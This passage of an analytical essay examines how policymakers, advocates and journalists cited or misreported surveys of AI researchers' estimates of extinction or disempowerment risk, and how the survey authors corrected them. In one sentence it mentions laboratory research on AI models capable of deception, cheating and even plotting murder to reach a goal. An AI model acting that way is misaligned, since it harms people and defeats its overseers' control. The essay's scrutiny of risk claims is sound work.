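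The date in the Lords report doesn't match those in the surveys by Grace's team. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2029 and a 10% chance of them doing every occupation by 2050. In the 2023 survey, published the month before the Lords report, those dates were 2027 and 2037. If the committee did mean one of these surveys, "industry" would also be wrong, because Grace's team invited conference authors wherever they worked.

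From this and the testimony of several witnesses, the committee concluded that there was a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materializing. That conclusion requires an estimate of how likely human-level AI is to end in disaster, as well as a forecast of when it will arrive. Respondents to the 2022 survey gave an average chance of 14% to an extremely bad outcome if high-level machine intelligence is developed. Multiplying that by the committee's 10% figure for such machines arriving by 2035 gives 1.4%. This leaves out disasters that weaker AI might cause and includes disasters that might come long after 2035, but it suggests that "remote chance" was a fair description of what researchers thought about the next decade.

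The committee then wrote that it was "highly likely" that these risks would not materialize within ten years. If it was using the intelligence analysts' scale, as the phrase "remote chance" suggests, "highly likely" means an 80% to 90% chance of no catastrophe, which leaves a 10% to 20% chance of one by 2034. That is several times higher than the remote chance in the same paragraph. The committee can't have intended this, since it then hoped that concern about existential risk would decline and urged the government not to let that concern distract from opportunities and "more limited immediate risks".

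### The Senate forum on doomsday

In December 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held a forum in Washington on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Unlike the British officials, the attendees were there to argue a case, and two of their written statements used expert opinion differently.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, was skeptical of apocalyptic warnings about AI. Omaar (2023) compared them to the fear that a particle accelerator in Switzerland would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She argued that policymakers first need to understand the threats better, quoting a 2020 survey by Sam Clarke and colleagues: "it is no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts find most plausible". She also proposed an institute to watch for artificial general intelligence, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial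 life.

Clarke's team had written to 135 people at organizations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. That response rate was more than three times that of Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the respondents were specialists in the dangers of AI, not a cross-section of AI researchers. Omaar mentioned neither the response rate nor the respondents' specialty. The sentence she quoted also describes the problem that led Clarke's team to run the survey, not one of its results. The answers may have supported her point too, but she didn't report any of them.

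The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took the opposite position. Its chief executive, Bourgon (2023), wrote that if smarter-than-human AI is built before people learn to align it, the most likely outcome is human extinction. He called for a US office with the power to license the most advanced AI development and for an international coalition to prevent smarter-than-human AI until it is safe.

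Bourgon cited no survey figure, although MIRI had been the fiscal sponsor of AI Impacts and the claim about half of AI researchers was widely known by then. The survey may not have seemed helpful to him. Only 9% of the 2022 respondents gave the worst long-run outcome a chance of 50% or more, so quoting the results in full would have shown that most researchers were far less pessimistic than MIRI. (The comparison is rough, because Bourgon's prediction assumed that nobody had solved alignment, and the survey question did not.)

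He did refer to "a growing number of AI researchers" who thought human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade. He gave no source, but the 2023 results, published a month later, were consistent with the claim. The combined forecast for when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 13 years earlier than it had been in 2022.

According to MIRI's summary of press coverage, Schumer also polled the forum's seventeen participants, giving them thirty seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", meaning their personal probabilities of disaster and of a good outcome. Grace's respondents, by contrast, had a written definition of the outcome. An average of Schumer's seventeen answers would mostly reflect whom his office had invited. The forum met in private, so the written statements don't show whether anyone questioned the numbers.

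The table compares the four uses of surveys in these British and American documents. None of them included the number of respondents or the response rate.

| Source | What it took from a survey | Did it identify the survey? | Used to argue for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasburger, in Hansard | A majority gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | Only as "a 2022 survey" | A moratorium |
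| UK government, *Future risks* | A 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2068 | Yes, in footnotes | Preparing for several possible futures |
| House of Lords committee | A 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035 | No | Attention to nearer risks |
| Omaar | Experts' preferred scenarios are unclear | Yes, in an endnote | Studying the threats first |

Only Strasburger's figure came from a question that included disempowerment or another outcome besides extinction.

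### Signatures in place of percentages

In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, staff wrote that regulation was especially urgent because of the existential risks that "many believe" AI poses. As support, they cited two open letters from 2023, one calling for a six-month pause and the other describing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. They also listed prominent signatories, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

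The second letter has one advantage over the survey, because its signers endorsed a sentence about extinction alone, whereas Grace's respondents never answered a question on that alone. But like the 2026 statement by AI company employees, the letter gives no probability and doesn't show how many people chose not to sign.

Staff misdescribed signatories in ways similar to how reporters misdescribed survey respondents. They described the endorsers of the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 set of guidelines for AI, as 1,200 "leading experts in the field of AI". They named two, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Stephen Hawking, but Hawking was a physicist. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opened with a letter warning that loss of control could result in human extinction. Staff attributed the letter to current and former OpenAI employees, but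 in the passage they quoted, the signatories describe themselves as employees of "frontier AI companies".

The evidence that signatures influenced a decision is better than the evidence that any survey did. In 2018 the California Legislature formally endorsed the Asilomar Principles as guiding values for AI policy. The endorsement was symbolic and doesn't show that the open letters decided the fate of SB 1047, which the state Senate passed 32 to 1 and Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. In the first lines of their paper, Grace and colleagues list Newsom's office among the decision-makers working on AI's opportunities and threats.

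When California considered a successor bill the next year, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) referred to catastrophic harms that "many experts have warned of". British officials had used "many experts" for people who thought such harms very unlikely. Both statements are true, but each covers only part of expert opinion. In 2023, 58% of Grace's respondents gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 5% chance and 42% gave it less, with more than a thousand people in each group.

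The most ambitious American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the "frightening" stories about technology companies that appear nearly every day. Common Dreams reported that 68% of the more than 1,300 likely voters in a poll accompanying the bill supported the pause and the ban. That figure measures support for a policy, not beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is.

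*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw AI capable of "the disempowerment of humanity", which Grace's survey also asked about. The bill gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. Grace's respondents received no such example, so some may have been thinking of people gradually handing over control, which a ban on AI that can plan a takeover might not prevent.

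A separate bill, by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes a safety law. It begins with warnings from company chiefs, from Hinton and Bengio, and from two open letters. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Representative Brad Sherman's office, instead cites laboratory research in *Nature* on models capable of deception, cheating and even plotting murder in pursuit of a goal. Such experiments differ as evidence from the percentages that researchers guess in surveys, because other researchers can repeat the experiments and dispute what they mean.

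## What have the survey authors corrected?

Katja Grace has publicly answered many misreadings of her surveys, nearly all of them by skeptics. She has conceded that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary of her results, but in her fullest reply she names no campaigner or journalist who used it. Other writers have also copied a mistake about the 10% threshold from her team's own paper.

### The 2023 thread

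In early April 2023, less than two weeks after the *New York Times* essay by Harari and his co-authors, Grace posted a Twitter thread about response bias. She had already given several reasons to think that worried researchers had not distorted the 2022 results much. Her team had kept the invitation vague. They had also compared respondents to the 2016 survey with a random group of non-respondents and found that their demographics were not very different. The team had offered most of the 2022 participants $50, though she doubted that this had raised the response rate much.

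The thread seems to have reassured at least one skeptic. In an online discussion of Tegmark's essay, a reader complained that "half of AI researchers" meant half of the 17% who had replied. Someone linked to Grace's thread, and the reply was that these precautions made the sample seem more representative. But someone also remarked that only 20% of respondents had answered the general version of the question, which wrongly suggests that the other 80% skipped it. That misunderstanding is about how the team assigned the questions, so evidence about who took the survey can't correct it.

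Twitter users also tried to correct one another. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) preserves a note from late April in which a user accused a post of misrepresenting the 2022 survey, citing the median respondent's 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That figure is right, but it would not refute a post claiming that about half of respondents gave at least 10%, because 48% did on the same question in 2022.

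### The FAQ of October 2025

Grace published her fullest correction two and a half years later, on October 31, 2025, in her FAQ for AI Impacts. She wrote that "various misunderstandings" had "proliferated" and led people to underestimate the survey's methods. She wanted to clear up the confusion before people interpreted the 2024 results.

Ten of the FAQ's twelve questions answer objections to the survey. She gives a flat "no" to six of them: that many respondents skipped questions, only a handful answered the extinction questions, many dropped out, the response rate was low, the survey was small, and no academic journal would take it. She is less definite about whether worried people inflated the results ("probably not"), whether the team wanted to please its funders ("unlikely"), and whether people who say 5% mean something far smaller. The remaining objection is that nobody should guess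 about such uncertain events at all. She defends guessing but calls the results rough.

Most of her flat answers are about things anyone can count. In 2023, for example, 90% of the people who saw the most-skipped normal question, which asked how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher, answered it. Her "no" on the response rate is harder to accept, because non-response bias is still possible at 15%.

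The FAQ also answers critics of one survey with figures from another. Melanie Mitchell, Sundin and Weiss-Blatt were writing about 2022, when 311 of the 738 participants answered an extinction-or-disempowerment question. Grace replies that "roughly everyone" answered one, which was true in 2023. She tells readers that the other surveys were very similar and lists the biggest differences as some added questions and the move from two venues to six. She doesn't mention that in 2022 her team gave these questions to only some of the participants. A reader could therefore come away thinking that Mitchell had miscounted, when her figure of 81 people was about right. (One footnote adds to the confusion by labeling the 2023 medians "2022".)

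None of the ten objections comes from the other side of the argument. The FAQ doesn't discuss the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction, although that claim was by far the best-known use of the survey. Grace comes closest in her list of limitations, where she grants that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead. She says the results "lend themselves to" this, without faulting anyone in particular, but her own organization had made the same simplification in the headline of its January 2024 press release.

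She introduces the limitations by saying they don't affect the findings about researchers' concern over "extinction or similar", which is fair as long as the claim includes "or similar".

### What changed in the paper

The journal version of the 2023 results came out the same month as the FAQ. Its wording about extinction is slightly more careful than the preprint's, though not consistently. The preprint wording in the table is from the revision of October 8, 2025, which is still headed "January 2024".

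| Passage | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, what 48% of the optimists gave at least a 5% chance | "extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction" | "extremely bad outcomes" |
| Abstract, share who gave at least a 10% chance | 37.8% to 51.4% | 38% to 51%, "depending on how we asked" |
| Long-run question, change in the share at or above 10% | "from 48% in 2022 in 2023", with a number missing | From 48% to 38% |
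| Long-run question, people who gave 25% or more | One in ten | Left out of this passage |
| Extinction-or-disempowerment questions, 41% to 51% of respondents | "greater than 10%" | "greater than 10%" |

The change in the first row is an improvement, because the long-run question offered extinction only as an example. Adding "Depending on how we asked" also helps readers see that the range comes from different questions and isn't a margin of error. But Grace and colleagues kept "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?" as the heading above the three questions that also cover disempowerment. A journalist who relied on the heading would make the simplification that Grace warned about that month.

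The new abstract also says that the team took significant steps to limit bias and that "most groups responded at similar rates". It does not give the overall response rate of 15%, which a reader would need to judge that reassurance. One reader of the preprint had complained that the rate appeared only deep inside the paper, when papers in that reader's field usually state it at the start.

One revision made the text less accurate. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that "as in 2022" a majority of participants saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and that this result held across four questions. In the journal version, the sentence begins "In both 2022 and 2023" and still describes four questions, with two for each participant. That description is wrong for 2022, when there were only three such questions and many participants received just one.

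### "Greater than 10%"

The wrong threshold in the last row of the table passed peer review, although the abstract and the discussion section both give *at least* 10%.

The published median shows which wording is right. The 661 people who answered the loss-of-control version of the question gave a median of 10%. When their answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the median is the 331st. None of the first 331 answers is above 10%, so at most 330 people (49.9%) answered more than 10%.

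The paper's figure for this version is 51.4%, or 340 people. If all 340 had answered more than 10%, the median, which is the 331st-highest answer, would also have been more than 10%. The two published figures are consistent if the 340 people answered 10% *or more*, in which case at least ten of them must have answered exactly 10%.

The same test can't distinguish between the two wordings for the other two versions, because a median of 5% is compatible with both. The caption of the preprint's chart, "10% or higher", also covers those two versions.

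The mistake was already in the preprint. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quoted the faulty sentence word for word, so its reporter can hardly be blamed for it. But the article also wrongly called the 5% medians "mean" predictions.

A year later, the academic paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reported that roughly 40% of respondents gave a ">10%" chance of catastrophic outcomes. It also said that "10% answered 2026" when asked when AI would exceed human performance. That appears to misreport a year to which respondents gave a 10% chance as the answer of 10% of the respondents.

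### A correction in eleven days

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, confused the two in its own November 2025 report. The report covered the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes more than 300 experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and completes years of research in days or weeks.

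The institute announced that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But it had asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI, not how likely each scenario was.

Those can be very different numbers. One expert might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose something slower. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 23%, since that is the average share they expect. But only the second expert's answer is also the probability that the panel will judge progress to have been rapid, because the first is certain that most of the panel will choose something slower.

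Bouchard (2025) objected to the question on November 14 in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, mainly because respondents had to choose among three scenarios even if they expected less progress than the slow one described. The slow scenario was fairly ambitious. In a passage quoted in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the forum contributor titotal, it has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard then noticed that the institute was presenting predicted votes as probabilities, and titotal raised the same point with the institute.

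On November 25 the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is clumsier but accurate, and the institute's announcement now has a note about the change. The institute defended its choice of scenarios, replying that respondents only had to pick the best overall match and that the panel answers many other questions.

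Even this quick correction was incomplete, because an automated summary under the announcement still said that experts gave "only a 23% chance" to very rapid progress.

### Did the newspapers and magazines correct their essays?

Weiss-Blatt ended her 2023 Techdirt article by calling on *The New York Times* to correct the essay by Harari and his co-authors, and on TIME to correct Tegmark's. TIME does not appear to have done so, since both of Tegmark's sentences about "half" of AI researchers were still on the page in August 2026. There is no sign of a correction from the *Times* either.

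She might have had a stronger case with a narrower demand. The *Times* would have found it hard to defend the essay's description of who had answered. (Weiss-Blatt's article needed a small correction too, since it said the survey team had contacted conference "attendees" when it had contacted authors.)

TIME's later reporting was better than Tegmark's essay. In a September 2024 profile of Grace, Pillay (2024) correctly described the respondents as more than 2,700 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. But Pillay also wrote that they "all agree" on the need to prioritize AI safety research, when 70% of those asked wanted society to prioritize it more than it did.

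Other writers did correct clear mistakes when someone pointed them out. In September 2025, Semafor corrected its story about 5% of researchers. After a reader objected that "48% of researchers" described only the people who had replied, a forum author changed the phrase to make clear that the figure came from a survey.

### After the FAQ

Grace's FAQ has had little visible effect on how people describe her surveys. In January 2026, three months after the FAQ appeared, Lord Strasburger cited the 2022 "majority" in the House of Lords. In February, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, called If Anyone Builds It, still led with the 2022 figure. Neither went against a direct request, since Grace doesn't tell advocates in the FAQ to stop using the 2022 results.

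The FAQ probably reached few of the people who quote the survey. A January 2026 list of posts on the AI Impacts blog shows six likes for the FAQ and 40 for the illustrated summary of the 2023 results. Likes are a crude measure of readership, but the 2022 claim had reached a much larger audience through TIME and *The New York Times*.

Some later writers have described the survey accurately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by a Harvard team, quoted the general question in full in March 2026, citing the 2024 preprint rather than the FAQ or the journal version. Three months before Grace posted the FAQ, AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) had also correctly described the result as a median of about 5% for "extremely bad outcomes like human extinction".

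## Where do the errors enter, and what would an accurate report say?

Corrections made years later reach few of the people who saw the mistake, so it helps to know where mistakes begin. Research on health news suggests that many exaggerations are already in the press release. Other studies show that writers state a claim with more certainty as they cite one another, which is closer to what happened to the claim about half of AI researchers.

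### Press releases and the stories that follow them

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers they announced and any news stories that followed (668 in all). It classed a release or story as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice than the paper, made a stronger claim about cause and effect, or applied an animal result to people when the paper had not. For example, if a paper reported only that wine drinkers had more cancer, "drinking wine increases cancer risk" would be an exaggeration.

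Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Exaggeration | Year of release | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release had | Stories that exaggerated when the release had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
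| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause and effect | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause and effect | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The result held up for cause and effect and for animal studies, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect the problem is how they measured advice, because their measure would count a journalist's sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate as an exaggeration.

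Journalists added some exaggerations themselves. Judging by the number of stories in each group, about 30% of the 2011 stories that overstated a cause followed a release that had not. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on scientists, who usually help to draft and approve releases. But their study was observational, and a confusing paper may have misled the press officer and the journalist separately.

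### Does careful wording cost coverage?

A press officer might accept some exaggeration if it got a study into the news, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In the 2011 sample, exaggerated releases got coverage slightly more often than careful ones (57% against 50% for claims about cause and effect), but the difference could easily be due to chance. In a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues describe, exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

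Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomized trial on 312 press releases that nine British press offices sent them just before publication. For a random subset, the team suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. For a random subset, it also suggested adding a plain statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. For the remaining releases, it suggested only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

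Press releases got coverage 55% of the time whether or not the team had suggested claims that better matched the evidence. News headlines matched the evidence slightly more often with the suggestions (56%) than without them (52%).

The trial's finding of equal coverage is weak evidence, because most press offices were already writing carefully. In the final releases, 91% of main claims about observational studies were suitably cautious with the suggestions and 82% without them, so journalists saw similar releases in both groups.

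The team also compared releases by their final wording, regardless of group. Coverage was again about equal, at 58% for releases that matched the evidence and 60% for the others. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did and 32% when it didn't. A fifth of stories explained whether the study could show cause and effect when the release did, and almost none when it didn't. These differences are much larger, but the wording may not fully explain them, because careful releases may differ from careless ones in other ways.

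Press offices can change their habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found fewer overstated causal claims in releases after the 2014 study appeared, though they couldn't show that the study caused the drop.

### Claims that harden through citation

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed one medical claim through 242 papers. The claim was that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease also damages muscle in people with inclusion body myositis. Four papers from a single laboratory had data supporting it, and six papers had data that weakened it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the citations. Nobody had refuted the other six, but later writers mostly ignored them.

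Some writers also misreported the papers they cited. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as showing that the deposits come first. Another study found no sign of the protein in three of five patients and very little in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation.

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, did the same for two percentages, so their study is a closer parallel to the AI surveys. Writers have said for decades that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Puy's team collected 3,693 documents that made these claims or were cited for them. Only about 1.5% of the cited documents contained supporting data.

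Writers reported "up to 40%" and "40–45%" as simply 40%, and one reported a share of calories as a share of all food. An uncertain claim became firm in about 9% of the citation chains, and a firm claim became uncertain in about 8%. The available data are consistent with anything from 18% to 50% for crops and from 45% to 90% for water, so the famous figures are possible but far less certain than they sound.

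### From health news to AI surveys

The claim about half of AI researchers changed in similar ways. A forum writer who shortened Tegmark's essay to "a 10% risk of killing humanity" presented some researchers' estimate as the actual risk, much as "up to 40%" became 40%. Replacing "extremely bad" with "extinction" is like replacing "calories" with "food". Advocates who still quote the 48% from 2022 leave out the 38% from 2023, as Greenberg's writers left out the six inconvenient papers, though the advocates may not have looked for a newer figure.

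Encouragingly, anyone can check a claim about Grace's surveys against the published questions and answers, whereas most of the irrigation citations led to no data.

The studies of press releases explain less. AI Impacts' January 2024 headline about "human extinction" came before many news headlines with the same omission, but reporters dropped the word "median" from it on their own, and the 2022 figure spread through a talk and two essays. Sumner's team also looked only for exaggeration, so its results don't cover mistakes like Sundin's 4%, which made the survey look weaker than it was.

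Some errors enter before the press release. Sumner's team took each scientific paper as the standard, so its method would miss a mistake in the paper itself, such as "greater than 10%" in the article by Grace and colleagues. The forecasters' own report also contained the error that Bouchard noticed, which was presenting predicted votes as probabilities.

Other errors enter at the headline. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation used a reassuring headline about existential risk, but warned beneath it that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human aims. News headlines carry an extra risk because, as Adams and colleagues point out, the headline writer is usually not the reporter and is one step further from the source.

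Nobody seems to have collected every story about one AI survey and checked each against the questionnaire, so the share of stories with errors is unknown. It is also unclear whether careful press releases would help as much as they may in health news, where adding "may" can correct a headline about wine and cancer. A headline about a survey of AI researchers needs a share of people, a probability and an outcome, and it is wrong if any of them is missing or altered.

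### What pollsters should disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, revised its rules in June 2026. Its *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists what researchers must publish with their results: who paid for the survey, who was eligible, how the team recruited participants and whether it paid them, the survey dates, and how many people answered. Researchers must also publish the exact wording of the questions and anything earlier in the survey that might have influenced the answers.

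These rules are for pollsters, but they are also useful for checking news stories. The table applies some of them to the 2023 survey and to Gizmodo's story.

| What AAPOR asks for | Grace and colleagues | Gizmodo |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the survey | AI Impacts, with co-authors elsewhere | "researchers from Berkeley and the University of Oxford" |
| Who paid for it | Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Missing |
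| Who was eligible | Recent authors at six AI venues | Scientists with peer-reviewed AI papers |
| How the team recruited them | By email, with a $50 payment | Missing |
| Exact questions | Published | Missing |
| Dates | October 5–24, 2023 | "in December" |
| Number who answered | 2,778, with 655 to 1,321 for each extinction-or-disempowerment version | 2,778 |

AI Impacts is in Berkeley but is separate from the University of California, which many readers will take "Berkeley" to mean. Omitting the question wording did more harm, because Gizmodo wrongly linked the 5% to losing control of AI and readers had no way to notice the error.

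A news story can't include everything on AAPOR's list. ESOMAR, an international association of market and opinion researchers, sets a shorter minimum for published reports of a poll: who ran it, who sponsored it, the population, the sample size, the method and the dates. A story could meet this minimum and still contain Gizmodo's mistake, since the minimum doesn't include exact wording.

The response rate isn't among AAPOR's items for immediate disclosure either. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) gives researchers up to 30 days after a request to supply the records needed to calculate it, and the same time to supply the size of any subgroup. That could be a problem for surveys like Grace's, where the famous claim depends more on the 162 people who answered one version of a question than on the 738 who took part in 2022.

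The code also requires researchers to correct factual distortions of their data, in a forum as similar as possible to the one where the distortion appeared. AAPOR expects this of all survey researchers, including non-members. By that standard, a post on the AI Impacts blog is a poor substitute for a letter to *The New York Times* correcting the claim of "over 700" researchers in its guest essay. The number of people who answered a question is a fact, but the code allows for differences of interpretation, and Grace might put the word "extinction" in that category.

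AAPOR also doesn't want anyone to use "poll" or "survey" for AI-generated answers, so a reporter covering the November 2026 study that put Grace's question to 241 AI models should not call it a survey.

### Reading a low response rate

AAPOR wants researchers to report the response rate but warns readers not to rely on it. AAPOR's *Response Rates* (2022) explains that pollsters used to assume a higher rate meant more accurate results. Comparisons with census data then cast doubt on this, and some of the least biased surveys had fairly low rates. Pew Research Center's *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys* (2017) similarly describes low rates as a sign of possible bias but an unreliable measure of it.

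By this standard, a response rate of 17%, or even 4%, isn't enough to show that a result from Grace's surveys is wrong. Nor can Grace show that the result is right by saying, as she does in her FAQ for AI Impacts, that 15% is normal for a survey of this size.

AAPOR suggests looking at other signs of quality, such as little missing data, little measurable bias and agreement with other research. The 2023 survey does very well on missing data, because people answered nearly every question they saw. It does fairly well on measurable bias. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, although women and people who had studied in Asia responded less often and differed somewhat in their opinions. Zhang's and Karger's surveys had slightly lower medians but used different wording, so agreement with other research is harder to judge.

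The reassuring research on response rates also depends on having a correct answer to compare survey results with. Pollsters can check some results against a census. One team tested whether surveys found equal numbers of husbands and wives in heterosexual couples, since the true numbers must be equal. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for how many AI researchers fear extinction.

### Three sentences, rewritten

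Accurate sentences about these surveys don't have to be long. Gizmodo's story includes one that is 33 words long, and each rewrite below has fewer than 30.

Tegmark, an advocate, wrote that "half of AI researchers give AI at least 10% chance of causing human extinction". A correct version is:

> In a 2023 survey, nearly half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment.

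The rewrite had to add "nearly", the year, the words "who responded", and the other outcome. It could leave out which version of the question respondents answered, because the share across all three versions was just under 47%. The response rate can go in the next sentence, since readers can already infer from "who responded" that some people did not. An editor who dislikes "disempowerment" could write "loss of human power".

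Sundin, a skeptic, wrote in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that "this question had a response rate of four percent". He could have written:

Only 17% of invited researchers took the survey, and a random subset of them received this question. The claim rests on the 162 who answered it.

The corrected sentence keeps both facts that help his case, the low response rate and the small number of answers. It had to add the random assignment, or readers would assume that everyone else had skipped the question. It could leave out the 4,271 invitations and the 738 participants, which might lead readers to divide the wrong numbers. But it no longer supports his headline, because a low response rate makes the 50% uncertain without showing that it is false.

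Gizmodo, the news outlet, opened its story with a "5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That sentence could become:

> At least half of the AI researchers who responded to a 2023 survey gave a 5% or higher chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment.

The main correction is to remove the mention of loss of control, which belongs with the median of 10%. The sentence also needed to say that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or higher. It could then leave out the word "median", since this wording expresses the same thing more plainly.

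Scientific American did something similar in an article critical of the survey. It quoted the clause about disempowerment, then reported in eleven words that half of respondents had given "a probability of 5 percent or more".
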